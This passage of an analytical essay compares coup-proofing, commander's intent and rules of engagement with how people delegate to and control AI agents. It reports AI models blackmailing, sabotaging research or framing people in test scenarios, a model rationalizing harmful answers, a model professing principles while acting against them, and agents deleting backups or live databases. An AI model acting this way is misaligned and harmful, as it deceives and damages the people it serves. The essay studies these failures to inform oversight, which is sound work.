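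Relaxing control may also have been less risky for Saddam than it looked. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. Saddam also kept part of the Guard in Baghdad to protect him. So Iraq's recovery shows that an army can improve quickly when its ruler lifts these restrictions, but not that Saddam could safely have lifted them in peacetime.

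### Losses and defeats in many wars

*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) tested whether the pattern holds more widely by comparing attackers with defenders in battle. The more coup-proofing the attacking side had done relative to the defending side, the more of its soldiers died for each defender killed.

Talmadge warns against judging armies by how many soldiers they lose. An army may lose few because it fights well or because it runs away, and it may lose many because its leaders are poor or because its soldiers refuse to give up. The ratio of the two sides' losses is a better measure than a simple count, but it has the same problem when one army collapses.

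In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, Narang and Talmadge (2018) studied who won interstate wars over roughly the last century. They asked 13 questions about each country that fought, such as whether it had ever had a military coup and whether an intelligence service watched the army. They needed more than a country's coup record because an absence of coups can mean opposite things. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, but in Iraq this was because Saddam had purged anyone who might have led one.

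Armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*. Armies with a large role in running their country lost at nearly three times the rate of others. Ideological training, paramilitary organisations and heavily armed police had no significant effect on who won.

Those null results fit North Vietnam, where soldiers were taught plenty of ideology and still fought well. They also suggest that a ruler does less harm by adding guards than by removing good officers, although a study of few wars can miss a real effect. They are harder to reconcile with Pilster and Böhmelt's finding. In *Coup-proofing and civil war* (2016), a review of this research, Sudduth treats that finding as evidence about counterbalancing, which means dividing armed power among rival forces. Perhaps counterbalancing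 makes an army lose more men but rarely changes who wins the war.

In both studies, coup-proofing and defeat may have a common cause, since poor countries with weak governments tend to have more coups and worse armies. Narang and Talmadge allowed for differences in regime type and material strength, but data of this kind never capture everything. Defeat can also cause coup-proofing, because a ruler whose army is losing may purge it for fear that it will blame him. Saddam did the opposite and loosened his control because he was losing, which makes loose control look less effective than it is.

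The wars in the data are also a selection, because a ruler who knows that his army is weak may avoid fighting. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that such rulers make up for the weakness with alliances and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which would hide part of the damage to their armies. Another study by Sudduth, *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* (2017), found that leaders coup-proof less as the risk of a coup rises. Splitting or purging an army can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, so a ruler may have to wait until he is fairly safe.

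Because these biases point in different directions, the threefold difference is a poor estimate of how much coup-proofing harms an army. The evidence that it does some harm is much stronger, because the case histories and both sets of statistics all point to harm.

### Whether coup-proofing prevents coups

Powell notes that coups removed more than half of the 500-plus leaders who lost power by irregular means, which also include revolts, assassinations and invasions. Weakening the army can therefore be rational for a ruler even if his country suffers for it.

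Suppose a ruler faces a war once every 20 years on average. He would lose a fifth of these wars with a strong army and three-fifths with a weak one, so his yearly risk of defeat is 1% with the strong army and 3% with the weak one. Suppose also that the yearly risk of a coup is 6% with the strong army and 3% with the weak one, and that either a defeat or a coup would end his rule. His total yearly risk of losing power is then about 7% with the strong army and 6% with the weak one. He is safer with the weak army, although his country will lose three times as many wars. But if weakening the army only reduces the risk of a coup from 6% to 5%, his total risk rises to about 8%.

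The evidence on how well rival armed forces protect a ruler from coups is mixed. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, Powell found fewer coup attempts, and fewer successes, where paramilitary forces were large compared with the army, but the number of separate military organisations made no difference. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that counterbalancing the army with other forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. But it doesn't deter soldiers from trying, according to De Bruin in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, and the resentment it creates can provoke new attempts. In her data, creating a new militia or intelligence service raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while creating a presidential guard had no significant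 effect, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer but leaves the underlying risk of a coup high. Diem did not gain even the extra time in office. His army overthrew him after eight years in which he had done much to keep it from fighting well.

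In *Trading Coups for Civil War*, Powell (2014) found that efforts to prevent coups raise the risk of civil war. His later study of authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 found this effect only where the risk of a coup was high. He thinks this is because rulers in that position won't send their best and most loyal troops away from the capital.

Iraq's prime minister Nuri al-Maliki replaced experienced officers with loyal ones and took direct control of the special forces, which he expanded from about 4,500 to 10,000. In 2014, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. That August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed elite troops around Baghdad to protect his position.

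### Would better officers be more loyal?

Quinlivan believed that rulers could have a skilled army and still be safe from it. He argued that professional officers understand how much can go wrong in a coup, so they are less likely to attempt one and easier to detect if they try. His examples were Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iraq, where rulers had created parallel forces strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital. He thought these forces let a ruler build a much larger regular army with greater confidence.

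Talmadge finds that rulers who fear their own army suppress its skill, as South Vietnam's presidents did. She also doubts that a parallel force is enough protection, because even a good one might lose to an effective professional army.

Talmadge has the better evidence about what rulers do. But rulers can misjudge their officers, so their fear of skill doesn't prove that skill makes officers more likely to rebel. To test that, someone would have to compare the loyalty of skilled and unskilled officers who had similar grievances and opportunities. Both views could be partly right, since skill may make an officer more cautious about starting a coup and also more likely to succeed if he does.

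McMahon (2015), in *Protecting the State*, questions whether a ruler has to choose between a strong army and his own safety. In a model he developed with Branislav Slantchev, officers who overthrow their ruler still have to defeat the country's foreign enemy. A serious threat from abroad therefore makes them more loyal, and a ruler who knows how serious it is can safely give them more resources. But if the army knows more about the threat than he does, he may give it power when it has little reason to stay loyal. McMahon also argues that a ruler can trust reliably loyal officers with a more powerful army, and he sees the Republican Guard as an example.

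### Suspicion of AI agents

Suppose the engineer suspected her AI agent of disloyalty. She could leave the supplier's deadline out of its instructions and split the work, so that one agent copied the records and another compared the totals. She could also keep the two from communicating and have a third watch them. These measures would make it hard for any one agent to destroy the data and hide what it had done. But when the unreadable birth dates turned up, the first agent could not weigh a delay against a faulty copy, because it would not know the deadline. It also could not tell the second agent why the totals were wrong.

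These measures resemble the command and information practices Talmadge describes. Choosing a less capable model because it seems less dangerous resembles promoting mediocre officers. Keeping agents apart is also likely to lower their performance. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups of agents that had no contact with each other did worse on average than single agents.

The military evidence suggests that watching an agent does less damage than restricting what it knows or can do. North Vietnam's political officers watched combat commanders without giving them orders, and paramilitary forces had no clear effect on who won wars. But De Bruin found that counterbalancing works because some soldiers have a reason to resist the others. Two copies of one AI model have the same training and may have the same faults, so one may not resist what the other attempts. A model from a different developer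 is closer to a separate guard with its own recruits, though similar training data could still give both models similar faults.

A developer can shape an AI agent's goals directly in training, an advantage no ruler had over his officers. Officers arrive with families, ambitions and political views, and a ruler can only select among them, reward them or threaten them. If McMahon is right that reliably loyal forces don't need to be weak, successful training would remove much of the reason for the restrictions.

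But the developer also has to know whether the training succeeded. Saddam could judge an officer by his home town, his relatives and years of personal acquaintance, and he understood what officers wanted because he wanted similar things himself. An AI agent has no comparable history, and it might behave well because it is loyal or only because it has not yet had a worthwhile opportunity to betray its developer. Armies offer no guide to an AI agent's motives, so evidence on whether current models can be trusted has to come from tests of the models themselves.

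Rulers and AI companies also have different incentives to give up capability for control. A ruler could lose his office and perhaps his life in a coup, while the whole country shared the loss from a weak army, so he had a motive to weaken the army more than was good for the country. An AI company loses output when it restricts its agents, but other people may suffer much of the harm if a powerful agent turns on its principal. The company therefore has a motive to restrict its agents less than the public would want.

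## Stating intent to officers and to AI agents

Even a loyal agent can do the wrong thing if it misunderstands its principal. Detailed orders keep this risk fairly small, because the subordinate only has to follow the steps. A commander who leaves the method open has to explain what she wants well enough for the subordinate to choose the steps, even in situations neither of them foresaw. Armies have a standard form for that explanation, but when a researcher tested it on American officers, it failed about half the time.

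### The parts of an intent statement

The U.S. Army manual describes three parts that an intent statement may have. The purpose is what the operation contributes to the larger plan. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to succeed, such as holding a certain piece of ground, and each should come with a reason. The end state is the condition that the commander's own troops, the enemy, the ground and the civilians on it should be in when the operation ends.

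Suppose a brigade has to protect a bridge. The purpose is to let the division cross the river on Thursday. The key task is to keep enemy artillery out of range of the bridge, because one hit could close it for days. In the end state, the bridge is intact, the enemy is behind the next ridge and the road is clear of refugees.

Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember and understand this statement easily, so it should be no longer than a short paragraph. Two levels down from a brigade are its companies. A company commander may have orders from his battalion to hold a hill. If the enemy ignores the hill and starts setting up guns in the valley behind it, the order no longer helps the company commander, and his battalion commander may be out of reach. If the company commander knows what the brigade is trying to do, he can work out that the guns matter more than the hill.

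Commanders should write the statement of intent themselves and deliver it in person if they can, so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. Field Marshal William Slim, who led a British army in Burma in the Second World War, let others write his operation orders, except for the paragraph on what he meant to achieve.

Intent statements often turn into plans. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements, ranging from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center was proud of his statement, but most of it told each unit where to go and what to do there. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied that the battalion had to get one particular job right, or a neighbouring task force would not get through. That answer was a better intent statement than the written one because it gave a reason that would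 still apply if the plan changed.

Such statements mix up the overall aim with the plan for reaching it. In his 1997 monograph *Initiative and Intent*, Ryan calls the aim "intent" and the plan "intentions". He found that American commanders and doctrine writers had used the two words interchangeably since 1905. He thinks both the aim and the plan are useful to know, in different circumstances. A company that has lost its way needs to know the plan so that it can rejoin it, but if the plan has collapsed, the company needs to know the aim.

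### Grant's letter and Sherman's reply

On 4 April 1864 Ulysses Grant, the new commander of all the Union armies, wrote to William Sherman about the coming campaign. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, then get as far into enemy country as he could and damage its resources for war. Grant explained that all parts of the army would work together. He added, "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," and left Sherman free to do the work in his own way, but asked to see his plan as early as possible.

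Sherman sent it six days later. He put his task into his own words and promised not to let side issues distract him from it. He also wrote that he would keep Johnston too busy to send any troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The Army manual's excerpt from Grant's letter doesn't mention keeping Johnston busy, but Sherman could work it out from what Grant had told him about the armies acting together.

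This makes the reply a good brief-back, because a subordinate who doesn't understand an order can repeat it word for word but can't easily draw a correct conclusion from it. The exchange also took place before the campaign began, when Grant could still have corrected a misunderstanding with another letter. The example shows what a brief-back should contain. But the Army chose it as a model, and the two men had fought together for two years, so it is little evidence of how often officers who know each other less well give brief-backs this good.

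### An experiment with four battalions

In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and researcher, tested how well company commanders understood their superiors' intent. Two tank battalions, a mechanised infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. They thought the exercise was only practice in developing orders.

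Shattuck then presented all 16 company commanders with two unexpected situations. In one, the company could no longer carry out its mission but could still help achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's intent contained enough information to choose a response in both cases. Each battalion commander described what he expected his company commanders to do and afterwards judged whether their decisions matched his intent.

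The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53%. But in three of those 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by luck. In three others, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, and he accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines." Without these six, only 11 of the 32 decisions matched, or 34%.

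The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. The length of service made no visible difference to their success, but their way of working did. The successful ones first established where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't refer to the intent statement.

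Their mistakes had other causes too. One company commander wanted to move his unit without enough time to do so, and the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way. Others would not act without more information, overlooked reports they already had, or stuck to their assigned mission when nearby events threatened the battalion's purpose. Sometimes the two commanders meant different things by a technical term such as "delay".

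The sample is small. Even if the 32 decisions were independent, the true rate under strict scoring could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. They were not independent, because each company commander made two of them. Shattuck also had no group that worked without an intent statement, so the experiment doesn't show how much the statements helped. Perhaps the officers who consulted the statement were more careful anyway. A decision could also be good even if it differed from the one the battalion commander had in mind.

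Still, all 16 company commanders had briefed their plans back, and at least 15 of the 32 decisions went wrong. Briefing back a plan shows whether a subordinate understands it, which matters least when a surprise has overturned it. Shattuck therefore proposed an exercise in which the battalion's second-in-command writes three to five surprises. The commander and his subordinates separately think aloud on video about what they would do, then watch the recordings together and compare their reasoning. The four battalion commanders found the experiment worthwhile, but nobody measured whether such training improves later decisions.

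### How shared intent decays

An intent statement is based on expectations about the battle that are no more reliable than the forecast behind a detailed plan. Even a well-understood intent goes out of date as the battle departs from those expectations, so Lythgoe wants commanders to keep renewing it.

Suppose the enemy destroys the bridge on Wednesday. One company commander remembers that the division has to cross the river and starts looking for a ford. Another decides that the brigade now has nothing to protect and goes to help a neighbour. Both are acting on the intent as they understood it, but they are no longer working together. Neither misheard the intent, and a better-written statement might not have prevented this unless the brigade commander had considered that the bridge might be lost.

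Lythgoe has no measurements of how fast understanding decays. Shattuck's results are compatible with Lythgoe's view, since the company commanders made mistakes when the situation had changed, but Shattuck tested them only once, so he could not track their understanding over time.

### What AI agents do when information is missing

An AI agent has a similar problem whenever a user leaves something out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by taking complete task instructions and deleting the goal (what to produce), constraints (such as a deadline or a budget), inputs (which file or database to use) or context (such as who "the team" is). In some trials, the agent could ask a simulated user who knew the missing information.

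The table gives results for 100 tasks that required agents to use various software tools. An agent counted as solving a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Complete instructions | Information missing | Missing, but agent could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
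| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The drop from 100% to under 50% overstates the effect of an ordinary vague request. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that the three strongest models could solve, and they selected half of the incomplete versions from those that agents had always failed in trials. A more informative result is that the agents made up between 43% and 67% of the loss by asking questions, although the user would have told them everything they needed if they had asked the right ones.

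Success also depended on which kind of information was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of tasks with part of the goal missing, 37% with a constraint missing and 41% with an input missing, but 92% when only context was missing, which it could usually find or guess for itself. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than no mention of a file, because the agent was less likely to notice the ambiguity than the gap and confidently picked a file.

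Agents differ a lot in how readily they ask questions. On software repairs with information missing, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, though it started higher, at 79%. Instructions can change how often an agent asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and its results were worse.

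An agent that guesses wrong on a company's servers may do damage, unlike one that fails a test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. It varied how clearly the instruction described the action, how precisely the instruction named the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4, and could act without asking permission.

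Of the runs in which an agent acted, 68% were correct and stayed within the scope of the job when the instruction named the object exactly, compared with 9% when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. Vagueness about the action lowered this share less, from 51% to 29%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread or be hard to undo (64% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

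These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and the jobs deliberately included similar objects that an agent could confuse. But the results suggest that while a statement of purpose helps an agent choose between methods, it may not help at all in choosing between two databases with similar names. A principal should name the objects exactly, even when she leaves the method open.

### When a question is worth asking

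Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 of the incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection and supplied the missing information at different points in the work. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2. These are the success rates on the tool-use tasks, again with three attempts each:

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
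|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Explaining the goal to an agent helped almost as much after 10% of the work as at the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, so a late correction means starting again. A missing input affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by searching its environment.

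Each figure rests on at most 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences between rows mean little. Gulati and colleagues overstate their findings when they say in summary that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. On software repairs, agents that learned of a missing constraint after 90% of the work still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned of it.

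When not told to ask, the models asked about goals too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A principal should therefore not rely on the agent to raise a misunderstanding about the goal, and can instead require a brief-back near the start.

### Whether more instructions help

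To avoid the harm that missing information does, many programmers try to tell an agent everything in an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before every task. The file usually describes the code, the tools and the team's habits.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files on 438 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, and raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points and also raised the cost. Each of these changes in success rate may be due to chance.

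The agents mostly followed the instructions. They explored more of the code and ran more tests, but this extra work rarely turned a failure into a success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Code and Codex in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Those agents failed because they designed or connected the code badly, and no description of the project would have fixed that.

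These findings are compatible with those on missing information. Agents need to be told what they can't find out for themselves, such as which of two databases the user means, but they can usually learn how a project's code is organised by reading it. For one of the two sets of tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues also had an AI rewrite the task descriptions to make them precise, so the files had fewer gaps to fill. Similarly, under Army doctrine, a mission order should never repeat standard procedures or anything else the whole force already knows.

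Neither study varied file length while holding content constant, so they don't show that short files are better than long ones. They also measured only whether the code passed its tests. A file that stops an agent from using a forbidden library may be worth its expense even if it never raises that score. None of these experiments compared a goal with a list of steps for the same task, which would be the closest test of mission command against detailed command.

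### Rules and reasons in training

Like a commander writing an order, a company training a model can either give rules or explain its reasons and rely on judgment in cases that no rule covers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) mostly explains why the company wants certain behaviour, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules and adds worked examples. It ranks instructions by who gives them, so OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. The Model Spec also gives reasons, so the difference between the two documents is one of emphasis.

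Researchers have tested parts of this choice, though none of the experiments below compares models trained on those two documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic worked with Claude Sonnet 4, which blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime 22% of the time on average in fictional test scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its behaviour in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

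Training on examples that looked quite different from the tests was even more efficient. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of them (units of text, mostly short words or parts of words) matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. This is good evidence that what the AI learned carried over to new cases.

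The result is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both. Kutasov and colleagues also compared good behaviour with and without explanations, rather than a list of rules with a list of reasons.

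In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three versions of the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and being honest. The versions differed only in the reasons given for the rules. The first gave no reasons. In the second, the reason to follow the rules was that they were part of the model's constitution. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Then they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems.

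The three versions held up about equally poorly. Halfway through this training, models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the gap had nearly closed. The rules mostly changed the justifications in the harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution first gave a reason why their rules didn't apply, such as that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon." The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers.

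Khursheed and colleagues note that an earlier study by Li and colleagues found the opposite, that explaining the values behind rules makes a model less likely to reinterpret them. Both results may be right, because Li and colleagues did not then reward their models for breaking the rules. The newer study also gave its model an odd reason to avoid harm, that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, and a better reason might have held up better. With one small model and one training run for each version, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from giving reasons.

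A model can also learn to describe its principles without acting on them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a fictional charter for choosing which ship to send on a trading voyage. They then trained the models on 8,192 example decisions in which the ship the charter favoured was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the training examples favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money.

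They also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but never in the example decisions. GLM-4.5-Air followed these 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading about a rule helped, but much less than practising it, and even less when the documents contained no examples of the rule in use. Armies likewise don't expect officers to learn mission command from the manual alone.

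These experiments suggest that explanations can help a model handle new cases, as long as its later training doesn't reward something else. They give a company little reason to expect that a model will keep following a well-explained principle after training that works against it.

### Three ways to ask for a smaller cloud bill

Suppose the engineer's shop pays a cloud bill of $5,000 a month for rented computers and storage, and she wants an AI agent to cut it by 20%, or $1,000. She assumes most of the waste comes from test servers that run all night. In fact, the largest item is backups, which cost $2,000 a month, and half of that pays for copies more than 90 days old.

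**As steps.** She tells the agent to switch off the test servers at night and delete old log files. The first step saves $300 and the second saves $200, which cuts the bill by 10%. The agent leaves the backups alone because no step mentions them. But she has missed her target and still doesn't know where most of the money goes.

**As a bare goal.** She writes only "cut the monthly cloud bill by 20%". The agent sees that deleting every backup more than 90 days old would save exactly $1,000, and does it. The website works as before, and the lower bill makes the change look like a success. Four months later, someone discovers that a faulty program has been corrupting customer records since the previous year, and no clean copy is left. A more cautious agent might have asked first, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more cautious when a mistake would be hard to undo. Ji and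 colleagues also describe a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test system, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS and its backups.

**As intent with limits.** She explains that the shop can't raise its prices this year, so it has to spend $1,000 a month less. The agent should look for things the shop pays for but doesn't need. Afterwards, customers should notice no difference, and the shop should still be able to restore its data from any day in the past year. The agent must not delete any backups or change the live website. The agent finds an archive service that stores old backups for a fifth of the price. Moving backups more than 90 days old there saves $800 a month, and switching off the test servers at night saves another $300, so the bill falls by 22%.

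Even the third version can be misunderstood. To move a backup, the agent must copy it and then delete the original. The agent could read the ban on deleting backups as forbidding this and miss the target, or it could decide that the ban doesn't cover originals with a copy elsewhere. The archive may also take 12 hours to return a file, a delay the engineer never considered when she asked to be able to restore any day's data.

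A brief-back, in which the agent reads the bill and explains its plan before changing anything, would expose the problem in all three versions. Given the steps, the agent reports that they will save only $500 and that backups are the largest item. Given only the goal, it plans to delete a year of old backups, among other things, and she stops it. Given the intent, it asks whether it may delete the originals after copying them and whether a 12-hour wait is acceptable. She might answer that the wait is acceptable except for the customer database.

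The agent should explain its plan after it has read the bill, because until then neither of them knows about the backups, but before it starts deleting anything. She should also ask about a surprise, as Shattuck did with the company commanders. She could ask what the agent will do if it can't save $1,000 without deleting backups. It should answer that it will leave the backups alone and report the largest saving it can find.

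A good answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the model that Baines and colleagues trained kept endorsing its charter while choosing profit. To protect the backups whatever the agent has understood, she can give it an account that can copy but not delete them. After restoring a file from the archive herself, she can delete the originals.

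## Limits on delegated authority

The engineer's last precaution, an account that can't delete backups, is a limit. A statement of intent depends entirely on the agent's judgment, but a limit can still restrict the agent when that judgment is wrong. A limit can prevent serious harm while delaying very little work, though some limits delay everything and prevent almost no harm.

### River crossings and pursuits

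The U.S. Army manual lets commanders decide how much control to keep but lists factors they should consider. Tighter control is more appropriate when risk is high, when the situation is legally or ethically ambiguous, or when the plan requires many units to coordinate their actions. Looser control is more appropriate when there is good training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding.

A river crossing calls for tight control because a whole division may depend on two or three bridges. Engineers have to bring up boats and bridge sections while artillery suppresses the enemy's guns. Each unit has to cross in turn, because vehicles that arrive early pile up on the bank, where the enemy can shell them. A battalion commander who sees an opportunity and drives for the bridge out of turn can block everyone behind him.

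In a pursuit, the units are usually on separate roads, the enemy is in disorder, and openings close quickly. If one battalion takes a wrong turning, the others can carry on without it. Mistakes therefore spread less than they do in the river crossing, and delays do more damage. So a commander may control a battalion tightly as it crosses the river at dawn and loosely as it chases the enemy at noon, even though its officers are no more capable by then.

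The engineer's weekend includes both kinds of work. Switching the live website to the new database is like a river crossing because every customer has to go through it at once. Converting dates in a copy is more like a pursuit because a mistake stays in the copy until someone uses it.

The manual gives no weights for the items on its list, which often conflict. For example, an AI agent may be highly competent but share little of its principal's understanding of the situation. A commander who dislikes delegating can nearly always find an item on the list to justify keeping control.

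### Boundaries, phase lines and rules of engagement

A boundary is a line on the map between neighbouring units. A unit can move and fire inside its own area without asking its neighbour, but it must coordinate before firing across the line. A phase line runs across the direction of advance, usually along a road or stream everyone can recognise. Units report when they reach it, and the commander may order them to wait there until the others catch up. Like the upper limit in the economic model of delegation, these lines need little of the commander's attention once she has drawn them.

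Lines that limit delegated authority fail when the battle moves and the lines no longer fit it. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S. Army pushed forward the line beyond which aircraft could attack without coordinating with ground commanders. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor describe in *The Generals' War* (1995) how this kept aircraft from freely attacking Iraqi troops escaping north. The line was supposed to stop pilots from bombing their own side, but the restriction also covered ground with no American soldiers on it.

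Rules of engagement are orders about when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. They usually preserve the right of self-defence, and soldiers must still refuse unlawful orders. Some limits are easy to observe, such as a stream that soldiers may not cross, but others require a soldier to judge, often within seconds, whether the driver of an approaching truck is hostile.

In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in their barracks at Beirut airport. They were there as peacekeepers, and their sentries carried unloaded rifles to prevent accidental shootings. By the time one sentry had loaded and aimed his rifle, the truck was inside the building. The official inquiry under Admiral Robert Long concluded that the rules had made the Marines less ready for a terrorist attack. A loaded rifle might not have stopped the truck, but the rules had been written for a peaceful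 mission and stayed in force after it became dangerous.

### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence crews follow one of three rules for opening fire, and a commander can change the rule with a single word. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

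The difference between tight and free is what happens to an unknown aircraft. Let p be the probability that it is hostile, L the loss if a hostile aircraft gets through, and F the loss from shooting down a friendly one. Firing is better when

p·L > (1 − p)·F, or p > F / (F + L).

If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting an attacker through, the crew should fire when the aircraft is more likely hostile than not. If letting an attacker through is nine times as bad, they should fire at any aircraft with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. "Free" therefore makes sense when most unknown aircraft are hostile, and "tight" when most are friendly.

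Permission lists for AI agents work the same way. A list of allowed actions resembles "weapons tight", because the agent may do only what is listed, while a list of forbidden actions resembles "weapons free", because the agent may do everything else. The engineer forbade deleting old data, writing to customers and spending more than $200, which doesn't protect against dangers she didn't think of. A list of allowed actions would have protected against more of these, but it would also have stopped the agent from converting the birth dates unless she had foreseen that they would need converting.

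### The Patriot shootings of 2003

All three settings depend on knowing who is hostile. The Patriot, an American system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles, classifies targets itself. It can fire automatically or only with its crew's approval.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the criteria for that classification were too broad. The Tornado also didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment was faulty.

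The crew had about a minute to decide. Their battery was waiting for its communications equipment, so they lacked the wider picture that other units had. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

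No weapons control setting would have saved the Tornado, because even "weapons hold" allows self-defence. The Patriot crew had the right to refuse to fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. A person who approves an AI agent's command after reading only the agent's description of it is in a similar position.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misclassified the aircraft, this time as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery had kept its launchers on standby until an officer ordered the crew to make them ready, believing that a person would still decide whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so standby was the only limit still preventing it from firing, and it fired once the launchers were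 ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. That was more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. With so many flights, a fatal error on just one in 20,000 is enough to produce two shootings. Because there were so few real targets, the two engagements against friendly aircraft made up 18% of the total of eleven. The Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

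### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The quoted phrase leaves a lot open to interpretation.

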